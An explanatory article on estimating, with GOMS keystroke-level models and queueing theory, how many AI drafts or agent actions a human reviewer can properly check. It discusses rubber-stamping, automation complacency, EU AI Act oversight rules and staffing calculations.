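# Simulating human reviewers to decide how much AI output they can check

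## Human review of AI output and the two ways it fails

Simulating human reviewers means using a computer model of human performance to estimate how many outputs of an AI system a person can properly check in a given time. It addresses a problem with gated review, in which an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a hospital may let a language model draft letters on condition that a doctor approves each one before it goes out. This protects patients only if the doctor really checks the letters. People who approve outputs without checking them well enough to catch errors are rubber-stamping, which can't be detected from a log of approvals.

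Such arrangements are better known as "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces that phrase to three separate traditions: aviation, where a person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an attack; and machine learning, where people supply the data for further training. Gated review is narrower, since a person always decides whether to let a particular output through.

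### Two cases

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 physicians for sixteen weeks at the university medical centre in Groningen, the Netherlands. When a patient sent a message through the hospital's records system, the language model GPT-4 drafted a reply. The physician saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let physicians send the draft straight to the patient. Physicians started from the draft for 58% of the 919 replies, and 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording.

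One of the drafts advised a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The physician saw that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which measures gut inflammation. They changed the advice to four weeks and added what would follow if the value was high.

A software developer who works with a coding agent has to make approval decisions far more often. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands for the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes default settings that required the developer to approve every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this meant dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users approved 97% of the requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the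 agent presented for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace the human check with an automated one by default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it, because most of the commands were probably harmless, as the company grants, and a developer may turn down a plan because they want something else. Telling reflex from sound judgement requires the catch rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer detects, and measuring that requires knowing which outputs were faulty. The Groningen study also lacks a catch rate. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that their results imply safe use, but they measured seconds and changed words, which don't show how many wrong drafts reviewers missed.

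### What a proper check takes

In both settings, a reviewer doing a proper check reads the output, compares it with an outside source (the patient's record, or the files that a command will change), decides whether it may take effect, and corrects it where it is nearly right. The correction workload is the time and mental effort this takes.

An AI draft shifts that workload more than it reduces it. Physicians in Groningen who used a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds composing the reply, against 88 seconds for those who started from blank, but they took 53 seconds before they began, against 34. The totals were 153 and 157 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, similarly reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the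 drafts and that the time savings were inconsistent.

Comparing output with its source is harder for agents because the source is less clearly defined. A reviewer may need the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the files to judge a single command. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

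The reviewer also has to be in a position to do all this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job. Control includes the ability to keep paying attention. The paper's example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person may then be ineffective even with a working stop button and good intentions.

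### Saturation and complacency

Saturation occurs when outputs arrive faster than reviewers can properly check them. At 153 seconds per message, a physician who did nothing else could answer about 23 an hour. If 40 arrive, either 17 wait or each gets 90 seconds, and opening the patient's record is an easy step to skip. Reviewers can clear the backlog from one busy hour if the next is quiet, but if the excess lasts, review becomes nominal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, predicts lasting excess wherever submitters can easily add material and review capacity grows slowly.

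Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its errors warrant because the system is usually right. In this failure, the reviewer has enough time to check. For example, a physician who handles ten messages an hour may stop checking drafts against the patient's record after a month of sound ones.

Adding reviewers relieves saturation but may do little for complacency, since each of them will also learn that the drafts are usually right. Worse, complacency can improve the figures a manager would use to detect saturation. A physician who approves each draft in 40 seconds without reading the record gets through 90 in an hour. The queue stays short, and anyone who calculates capacity from the log will conclude that this physician could take on more.

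Counting the errors that reviewers miss does not show which failure occurred either. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Overloaded peer reviewers would have missed those references, and so would reviewers who had time to check the reference list but trusted it.

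The two failures overlap somewhat. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. "There is time" therefore has to mean that the reviewer has enough time for the check but spends it on something else. Load can also contribute to both failures at once. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) makes this point about security analysts, who become more prone to complacency as they juggle more tasks. A lighter load may well reduce complacency, but no one can tell by how much from the length of a queue.

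### Complacency, automation bias and vigilance decrement

Automation bias and vigilance decrement are both easy to confuse with complacency. Automation bias is following an automated system's wrong advice instead of one's own judgement. Vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one monitors for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) dates the first major laboratory studies of it to Mackworth in 1948. In Mackworth's clock task, described in *Beyond detection rate*, people watched a moving clock hand for rare irregularities and noticed fewer as time went on.

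Suppose that a draft tells a patient to take 20 milligrams of a drug, and the patient's record has 10.

- In saturation, the physician has no time to open the record.
- A complacent physician has the time and leaves the record closed, because the drafts have been right for weeks.
- Under automation bias, the physician sees the 10 and sends the 20 anyway, supposing that the system must know of some change.
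- With a vigilance decrement, the physician opens the record late in a long session, looks at both figures and fails to notice that they differ. An hour earlier the same physician would have caught it.

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system failed to flag. To an observer, a miss of that kind looks just like complacency. The causes still matter for predicting these lapses, because a vigilance decrement depends on how long the reviewer has been on the task, which a clock can measure, while complacency depends on what the reviewer has come to expect of the system.

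### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that people cannot adequately check a machine's work is much older than language models. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, and then ask the person to make sure that the machine is working. Bainbridge thought this was nearly impossible. If a computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

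Bainbridge's paper already describes both failures. On speed, Bainbridge argued that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. On complacency, Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. The Groningen physicians were in a milder version of that position, since extra reading took up the time they saved on writing.

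Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. This limit may not apply to gated review, because a physician with a stack of drafts has something to read and decide every few minutes. However, errors among the drafts can be just as rare as faults in a plant.

### What European law requires

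The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment and border control, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

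They must also be able to remain aware of a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". The legal term is broader than the psychological one because it also covers a reviewer who over-relies on the draft by never opening the record. Awareness may be a weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

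Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a reviewer may check or a minimum time for each. It requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It gives a number only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. This is also the only case where the article explicitly requires gated review. In other cases, a person with the means to intervene can be enough.

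As of December 2026, the article does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to these dates, and the preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Most of those standards are still in development, and one could in principle cover workload in more detail.

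### The proposal to simulate the reviewer

A hospital therefore has to work out for itself whether a physician can check 20 drafts an hour or 60. If it waits until errors reach patients, the physician will already have formed the habit of approving drafts, but it can estimate the number beforehand by simulation. An analyst breaks the check into steps, such as reading the draft, finding the right entry in the record and correcting a sentence, and gives each step the time and mental effort that studies of human performance suggest. A computer then simulates a reviewer checking outputs at higher and higher rates, until the reviewer can no longer complete every check. The safe load is somewhere below that rate. The hospital can then hire enough reviewers to stay within it, or slow the AI system down.

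Parts of this approach have already been proposed. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes forecasting human workload by simulation, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer and hold back the agents or add people when the load exceeds it. The evidence is still limited. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* rests on the idea that data from the working environment can predict a decline in human review, which it presents as an untested hypothesis.

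Simulation suits saturation well, because saturation depends on how fast outputs arrive and how long each check takes, and a model can work with both. Complacency is harder to simulate. A simulated reviewer instructed to open the patient's record will open it for every draft, however reliable the earlier drafts were, unless the model also includes how a run of correct outputs changes what people check. Without that, the simulation gives a safe workload only for a reviewer who never grows complacent. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether any existing model can account for complacency.

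## Predicting how long one review takes

An analyst needs to know how long one proper check takes before working out a safe workload. Engineers have predicted such times since the early 1980s for people who repeat the same computer tasks all day. Their main tool is GOMS, a family of models that Card, Moran and Newell (1983) introduced in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*.

GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. A goal is what the person wants to do, such as repairing a sentence. An operator is an action that the analyst does not break down, such as a mouse click. A method is a sequence of operators that achieves the goal, and a selection rule determines which method the person uses when there are several. John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, give the example of someone deleting a phrase. If the phrase is longer than eight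 characters, the person marks it with the mouse and deletes it all at once. Otherwise they press the delete key once for each character.

In a GOMS model, an operator's duration can depend on something the analyst knows in advance, such as the number of letters to type, but not on what the person did earlier in the session. An analyst can therefore predict how long a task will take before anyone has built the system, by adding up operator times from earlier studies.

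### The keystroke-level model

The simplest member of the family is the keystroke-level model. The analyst lists every action in order, looks up the time for each and adds the times together. Card and colleagues gave these standard values:

| Operator | Action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key | 0.08 for the best typist, 0.28 for an average non-secretarial typist, 1.20 for someone who doesn't know the keyboard |
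| K | Click a mouse button | 0.20 |
| P | Point at something on the screen with the mouse | 1.10 (range 0.8 to 1.5) |
| H | Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.40 |
| D | Draw straight lines with the mouse | Depends on their number and length |
| M | Prepare mentally for the next action | 1.35 |
| R | Wait for the system | Depends on the system |

Olson and Olson report in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS* that later research confirmed the basic values and added times for more activities.

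An observer can see every operator in the table except M, the mental operator, so the analyst needs rules for where to put it. Card and colleagues start by placing an M before every keystroke that is not part of ordinary text or numbers, and before every pointing movement that selects a command. Four further rules then remove some of them:

1. If one action fully anticipates the next, delete the M between them. Someone who points at a button is already prepared to click it.
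2. If several keystrokes form a unit, such as the name of a command, keep only the M before the first.
3. If a keystroke ends a command immediately after another keystroke has ended the text inside it, delete its M. People quickly learn to press Return twice.
4. If a keystroke always follows the same fixed string, delete its M. If it follows text that varies, keep it.

The rules are based on the idea that people prepare for a familiar chunk of action as a whole and pause between chunks. Card and colleagues admit that the rules only approximate this, partly because experts differ in what they have learned to treat as one chunk. John and Kieras later added an M before a pointing movement that begins a direct manipulation, such as selecting text with the mouse.

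Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, advises placing an M wherever the user starts a task, chooses between strategies, recalls a name, looks for something on the screen or checks an entry before going on. Kieras calls deciding where to place Ms the hardest part of using the model, and recommends a slightly shorter M of 1.2 seconds.

### How accurate the predictions are

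To test the model, Card and colleagues filmed 28 experienced users of text editors, graphics programs and system commands. The users did 14 tasks, such as moving a sentence to the end of its paragraph, using a prescribed method that they had practised. For replacing a five-letter word in a text editor that used a mouse, the model predicted 6.4 seconds and the users took 5.7 on average. Over all the tasks, the typical error was 21% of the predicted time. It fell to 5% or 6% for the total time of a set of four or five tasks, because some overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

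Card and colleagues estimated the mental operator from the same recordings, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But any value from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds would have kept the error at or below 23%. A more serious limitation is that they discarded nearly a third of the recordings, in which users had made significant errors or used another method.

The users also worked from a manuscript on which someone had already marked the changes in red ink, so they never had to find out what was wrong with the text. Card and colleagues divide the time for a task into acquisition, when the person works out what to do, and execution, when they do it. The keystroke-level model predicts only execution. Acquisition took about 1.8 seconds when users had to look at the manuscript, and 4.0 seconds when they also had to find the place on the screen. In routine design work, where people have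 to think up each step, it takes 5 to 30 seconds. Most of the job in gated review is working out whether anything needs changing.

### NGOMSL and CPM-GOMS

NGOMSL, another member of the family, adds detail that the keystroke-level model leaves out. Kieras developed it to describe each method as a numbered list of statements in structured English. To estimate how long a task takes, an analyst adds up the times of the operators, plus a tenth of a second for each statement the user carries out. NGOMSL also predicts how long a procedure takes to learn, at about 17 seconds per statement and 7 seconds for each item to memorise, such as a menu name. John and Kieras used it to predict that moving a phrase in a word processor would take 16.4 seconds, compared with 14.4 under the keystroke-level model, and that learning the methods would take about 13 minutes. Such an estimate could help plan training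 for reviewers who use approval software. It would not cover learning to recognise a wrong dose, because NGOMSL leaves out knowledge of the user's field.

CPM-GOMS models people who do several things at once. CPM stands for both "cognitive, perceptual and motor" and "critical path method", a project management technique. The analyst draws separate rows for vision, hearing, thought, speech, eye movements and each hand. Actions in the same row happen one at a time, but actions in different rows can overlap unless one needs the result of another. For instance, a user can't recognise a word until their eyes have reached it. The critical path is the chain of dependent actions that determines the total time. Actions off that path have slack, so speeding them up doesn't reduce the total time.

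This makes CPM-GOMS suitable for fast, highly practised work. For highlighting a phrase in the word-processing task, it gives 2.2 seconds, while the keystroke-level model gives 4.2. John and Kieras think the shorter time is unrealistic because it assumes a user who knows exactly where to look and hardly has to think. A reviewer's main actions are also hard to overlap, because nobody can read a draft and its source at once. The keystroke-level model is probably better for gated review, but the idea of a critical path is still useful.

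### Project Ernestine

Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, tested CPM-GOMS on a real purchasing decision. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for the operators customers reached by dialling 0, who arranged collect calls, calls charged to a card and the like. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save about $3 million a year.

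The new workstation had a graphical display, filled the screen 0.88 seconds sooner, placed its most common keys closer together, and needed fewer keystrokes for most types of call. A simple calculation based on the faster display and fewer keystrokes predicted that the average call would be 4.1 seconds shorter, saving $12.2 million a year.

Gray and colleagues built models of 15 types of call on each workstation. They based the models of the old workstation on videotapes of operators at work, and those of the new one on the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. Weighted by how often each type of call occurred, the models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. Meanwhile, the company ran a four-month trial with 24 operators on each workstation and real customers, which produced records of more than 78,000 calls. After the operators'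 first month of learning, calls on the new workstation took 0.65 seconds longer, an extra cost of almost $2 million a year.

The critical path explains why the simple calculation failed. In one type of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added one near the end. The operator had made the early keystrokes while greeting the customer and listening to the request, so removing them saved no time. The added keystroke lengthened the call because it came when the operator had nothing else to wait for. The new display filled the whole screen faster, but it showed the first line 0.57 seconds later, and the operator needed that line to choose a greeting. The better keyboard also caused a delay. Its key for ending a call was on the right, so operators could no longer move the left hand to that key while the right hand was still typing, as they had on the old keyboard.

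On the old workstation, talking with the customer took up on average 64% of the critical path and keying only 6%, so redesigning the keyboard could not have saved much time. Buying a neater approval screen may likewise do little to speed up reviews, because reviewers spend most of their time reading.

The close match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds makes the models look more accurate than they were. For individual call types on the old workstation, their predictions ranged from 63% too long to 49% too short, and eight of the 15 were off by more than 20%. Many of these errors cancelled out in the average. Each model was also based on a single sample call, and in one of them a talkative customer made the call almost twice as long as usual for its type. An analyst who times gated review from one sample draft could likewise pick an unusual one. Still, Gray and colleagues correctly predicted the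 direction of the difference for 12 of the 15 types, which NYNEX had been about to learn from an expensive trial.

### An 81-second review

Suppose a reviewer checks a 120-word AI draft against 180 words of source text, which the software shows beside it. The reviewer reads both at 238 words a minute, decides whether the draft is right, and clicks a button to approve it. One draft in ten needs a repair, so the reviewer replaces a passage with 60 characters of new text. The reviewer types at the average non-secretarial speed and keeps both hands on the keyboard while reading.

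| Step | Operators | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 120 words at 238 a minute | 30.3 |
| Read the source | 180 words at 238 a minute | 45.4 |
| Decide and approve | H 0.40 + M 1.35 + P 1.10 + K 0.20 | 3.05 |
| Repair, in one draft out of ten | H 0.40 + M 1.35 + P 1.10 + press button 0.10 + P 1.10 + release button 0.10 + H 0.40 + 60 K at 0.28 | 21.35 |

The rules for mental operators (M) require only a few here. The reviewer prepares mentally once before pointing at the approval button, then clicks without a further pause. In a repair, they prepare once before selecting the faulty passage. The 60 keystrokes need no M because they are ordinary text.

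Reading takes about 76 seconds and approval about 3. A repair takes about 21 seconds, which adds about 2 seconds to the average because one draft in ten needs it. An average review takes about 81 seconds, so a reviewer who did nothing else could complete about 44 an hour.

If *p* is the share of drafts that need a repair and *n* is the number of characters in each repair, the mean time in seconds is

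75.6 + 3.05 + *p* × (4.55 + 0.28*n*).

The result for other values is as follows:

| Drafts that need a repair | Repairs of 60 characters | Repairs of 300 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81 s, 44 an hour | 88 s, 41 an hour |
| 1 in 5 | 83 s, 43 an hour | 96 s, 37 an hour |
| 1 in 2 | 89 s, 40 an hour | 123 s, 29 an hour |

When repairs are short, doubling the number of faulty drafts hardly changes the total review time. Errors add much more time when they are both frequent and slow to repair, as when a new version of the AI system starts to get whole paragraphs wrong.

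Reading accounts for 94% of the 81 seconds. Approving with a single key instead of the mouse would save 1.4 seconds per review, adding less than one review an hour. A source passage twice as long would add 45 seconds and cut the rate to 28 an hour. The prediction also depends on the assumed reading speed. John and Kieras give 0.29 seconds for perceiving and understanding a six-letter word, or about 207 words a minute. At that speed the average review takes 92 seconds and the rate falls to 39 an hour.

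Most of the 81 seconds is a word count divided by a reading speed. The accuracy that Card and colleagues measured applies only to the remaining time, about 5 seconds, because their model leaves out the time people spend taking in a task. The estimate is still useful for planning, but an organisation would do better to time its own reviewers reading its own material than to refine the keystroke estimate.

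### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes a skilled reviewer who follows a known method and makes no mistakes. A new reviewer is slower, mainly because they stop to check more often. In Kieras's example of deleting a file on a Macintosh, a new user needs seven mental operators, for steps such as checking that the right icon is selected. An experienced user needs only two, which roughly halves the time. In the review example, a few extra pauses would add little to the 76 seconds of reading.

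A bigger problem is that the keystroke-level model doesn't predict which steps a person will take to do a task, so the analyst has to supply them. That is easy if the software puts the right 180 words next to the draft. But a physician searching a patient's record may open two entries or ten, and a developer judging a coding agent's command may need to look at files nobody could have listed beforehand. John and Kieras restrict GOMS to routine skill, in which people recognise a situation and carry out steps they already know. They add that most computer work contains some routine skill, even where the main task is problem-solving. Gated review has routine steps, such as opening the record and clicking the button, but it can also involve tracing an unexpected value to its cause, which isn't routine.

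Because the simulation assumes error-free performance, its reviewer makes exactly the repairs that the analyst specifies. If the analyst specifies repairs for one draft in ten but one in five is faulty, the reviewer misses half of the faulty drafts, and the predicted time is still 81 seconds. This kind of prediction therefore doesn't include a catch rate. It also omits the time that real reviewers lose to their own slips, such as mistyping a correction and having to fix it.

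The weakest part of the example is the single mental operator (M) before approval. Kieras describes M as a routine act, such as remembering a filename, and expressly excludes lengthy problem-solving. Noticing that one text has 10 milligrams and the other has 20 may be close to such an act. Deciding whether 10 milligrams is right for a patient with failing kidneys is a different kind of thinking, so M's 1.35 seconds cannot be used to estimate how long it takes.

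If the draft contains eight claims and each needs one extra M, the average review takes 92 seconds. If each needs 5 seconds of thought, it takes 121 seconds, and the rate drops from 44 to 29 an hour. An analyst can't tell from the table of standard times which figure is closer. Leaving out judgement time makes every review look too short, so the error does not average out over a day's work as the random errors in the tests by Card and colleagues would.

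To get around this difficulty, Kieras suggests that the analyst assume the user already has the results of the hard thinking, as if written on a yellow pad beside the keyboard, and count only the remaining actions. The analyst then has to measure the thinking time by observation. For gated review, a hospital could time several physicians as they check a sample of drafts claim by claim, then add the result to the calculated time for reading and clicking. This would be less appealing than a prediction from standard tables alone, but it would give a realistic figure for the thinking time, which matters most.

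### Accepting a machine's suggestions

Most tests of keystroke-level models involve people entering commands or editing text, which is quite different from judging what a machine has written. Word prediction is a closer match, because the software suggests likely words as a person types, and the person either picks one or keeps typing. Levine and Koester (1994), in *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system*, modelled this for people with and without spinal cord injuries and predicted how much word prediction would increase each group's typing rate compared with typing every letter.

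When Levine and Koester set the users' times without reference to their actual performance, the predicted improvement was off by 11 percentage points for able-bodied users and by 53 for users with spinal cord injuries. A hospital relying on the forecast for the injured users could have badly misjudged whether the tool was worth having.

The standard times suggest why gains of this kind are hard to predict. Suppose that looking through the suggestions takes one mental operator, or 1.35 seconds. A user who needs 0.28 seconds a key could type nearly five keys in that time, so a suggestion has to save at least five keystrokes to help. For a user who needs 1.20 seconds a key, saving two is enough. The net benefit is the small difference between the typing time saved and the time spent looking, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal. The same holds for an AI draft, which saves writing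 but adds reading. Predicting how long a reviewer needs is safer than predicting how much time the AI system will save, because the saving also depends on how long the person would have taken without it.

### The time a diligent reviewer needs

The 81 seconds is how long a diligent reviewer needs under favourable conditions. Some people read faster than 238 words a minute, but everything else the example omits, from searching for the source to thinking about a difficult claim, would make a careful review longer. The figure of 44 an hour also doesn't allow for breaks or for drafts that arrive in bunches.

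A keystroke-level model includes time for reading every draft, however many sound ones have come before, unless an analyst deletes that step by hand. Without it, each review takes 3.05 seconds for moving the hand, preparing, pointing and clicking, which works out to 1,180 approvals an hour. The GOMS literature gives reasons to expect reviewers to skip or shorten their checks with experience. Kieras notes that experienced users skip verification and sometimes make errors as a result. In an experiment that John and Kieras describe, an expert repeated the same editing task 1,100 times and became 35% faster, mostly because the mental pauses shrank.

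Card and colleagues also assume that experts who know several methods for a task will use the fastest. Approving a draft unread is the fastest method for a physician whose goal has become clearing the queue, but it is not a method for finding out whether the draft is right. The analyst chooses the goal when writing the model, so a GOMS prediction cannot show when a reviewer has switched from one goal to the other.

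## From review time to the number of reviewers

A review time becomes a limit on load once an analyst sets it against the rate at which outputs arrive. Utilisation, the share of working time that a reviewer is busy with reviews, combines the two:

utilisation = arrival rate × mean review time ÷ number of reviewers.

At 81 seconds per review, one person can complete about 44.5 reviews an hour. If 40 drafts arrive each hour, that person's utilisation is 90%. While utilisation is above 100%, the backlog grows. Below 100%, a reviewer can in principle finish everything, but drafts still have to wait because several may arrive together and some take longer to check.

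### The queue formula

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes drafts in order of arrival. Drafts arrive at random, averaging λ an hour. Review times also vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. While busy, the reviewer completes an average of μ drafts an hour.

In the long run, the number of drafts in the system must rise from any level to the next as often as it falls back. It rises at rate λ and falls at rate μ, so having *n* + 1 drafts in the system is λ/μ times as likely as having *n*. Averaging over all these possibilities gives λ/(μ − λ) drafts in the system. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the mean time between a draft's arrival and the decision on it, in hours:

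1/(μ − λ).

For μ = 44.5, the results are as follows:

| Drafts arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean number waiting or under review | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 90% | 9 | 13 minutes |
| 43 | 97% | 29 | 40 minutes |

Going from 30 drafts an hour to 40 adds 9 minutes to the average wait before a review begins, and going from 40 to 43 adds another 27. These are long-run averages, and a single shift at 43 drafts an hour may end before the queue gets that long. More uniform review times would shorten the wait. If every review took exactly 81 seconds, the average wait at 40 drafts an hour would fall from 12 minutes to 6.

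Near full capacity, a small error in the review time has a large effect on the queue. At the slower reading speed that John and Kieras give, a review takes 92 seconds, so a reviewer can complete only 39 an hour. If 40 items arrive each hour, the backlog grows all day and the 13-minute delay in the table no longer applies.

### Simulating the queue

Real queues are messier, since messages may peak on Monday morning and urgent ones may jump ahead. Discrete-event simulation can handle both. The computer keeps a clock and a list of upcoming events, such as a draft arriving or a review ending. It moves the clock to the next event, updates the queue, draws a random duration for whatever starts next, and repeats. After thousands of simulated shifts, an analyst can see how often drafts waited more than an hour, or what one more reviewer would change.

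Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2014), in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, used this method for pairs of people who supervised 24 simulated search-and-rescue robots. When a victim appeared on a robot's camera, an event joined the queue. If no operator dealt with it in time, it left the queue and counted as a missed victim. The simulation was based on an experiment with 48 people, in which half of the pairs shared all the robots, and in the other half each person supervised 12.

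Queueing theory predicts that drafts are decided faster when reviewers share a queue. If 80 drafts an hour arrive for two reviewers with separate queues, the mean time to a decision is 13 minutes. With one shared queue it is 7 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. In the experiment, however, sharing did not significantly change how many victims pairs found or missed. It did reduce the workload participants reported, particularly for the more heavily loaded member of each pair.

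Gao and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each condition, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the experiment. But they had fitted the model to data from that same experiment. Matching those data is easier than predicting how a new team will perform. Cummings (2020), who simulated dispatchers for highly automated road vehicles, also favoured two people who share their tasks, and warned that such models give only broad estimates of future staffing.

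### The 70% ceiling

Research on supervisory control, in which a person oversees automated machines and steps in when necessary, suggests how much slack a reviewer should have. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies show operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. At 81 seconds per review, a 70% limit allows a reviewer to check about 31 drafts an hour.

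The figure comes from a handful of studies of aircraft and missiles. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace it to Schmidt (1978), who applied a queueing model to air traffic control. Schmidt found that delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Some increase would occur even if the controller never tired or made a mistake. In the formula above, the mean time to a decision rises from 2.9 to 4 times the review time over the same range, so Schmidt's result is better evidence about delay than about accuracy.

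Cummings and Guerlain measured performance itself in an experiment where people redirected cruise missiles in flight. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that people did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was fast or slow. An experiment with three loads can show that performance drops somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but not the exact percentage at which it drops. Cummings and colleagues describe the results as somewhat narrow in scope. Lee and colleagues add that the 70% effect reappeared in a 2010 study of unmanned aircraft.

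Lee and colleagues' own experiment found no threshold. Twenty-eight participants set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working in continuous spells after breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. The probability of an error rose linearly with utilisation, from about 28% at 33% utilisation to about 36% at 90%. Utilisation was calculated from the start of each break, so it rose throughout each spell of work. The extra errors may therefore partly reflect the time since the last rest.

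None of these people were reading text for mistakes. A 70% ceiling is still sensible because it leaves room for drafts that arrive in bunches and reviews that take longer than predicted, but it does not guarantee that reviewers who stay below it will catch errors.

### Staffing when the load grows

At 200 drafts an hour, reviewing alone would fully occupy 4.5 people. Keeping reviewers busy 70% of the time takes 6.4 people, so the organisation needs seven. If the number of drafts grows by 30% a year, it will need nine reviewers after one year and eleven after two.

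*Flow-by-Flow* develops this into a general argument about capacity. Reviewers can check outputs properly only while the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the time they have. If this workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while the organisation adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, it will eventually exceed the time they have, however large the initial margin.

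With 30% annual growth and no further hiring, doubling the staff postpones that moment by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time.

The paper presents the capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. It applies the argument to fields where anyone may submit material, such as patent examination. Hiring may keep pace in a hospital, because the number of drafts depends on the hospital's own caseload. It can also keep pace elsewhere if the number of reviewers grows by the same percentage as the work.

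### How many agents one person can supervise

A developer who supervises several coding agents has a different kind of queue, because an agent that is waiting for approval produces nothing new to review. Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar situation. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore it. Fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can manage, is

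fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

A person can attend to other robots while one robot works alone, which is called its neglect time. If a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review, one person can review 20/4 = 5 other agents while it works. Counting the first agent, that person can supervise 5 + 1 = 6 agents.

This is an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed group, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with the others. One person can't handle an agent that needs attention every 10 minutes along with four others that need 4 minutes of attention each.

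Six agents would also take up all of the reviewer's time, since six 4-minute reviews exactly fill a 24-minute cycle. In practice, agents finish at irregular times. If working and review times vary at random, as in the queue formula, each of the six waits an average of almost 6 minutes before its review begins. Cummings and Mitchell count such delays as part of what each machine costs:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

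A 6-minute wait reduces the result from six agents to three. This is too low, because three agents would delay each other less than six would. With four agents, the average wait is about 2.6 minutes and the formula gives 4.0. With five, it gives only 3.5. Four is therefore the largest group the formula supports when it uses the wait for that group size.

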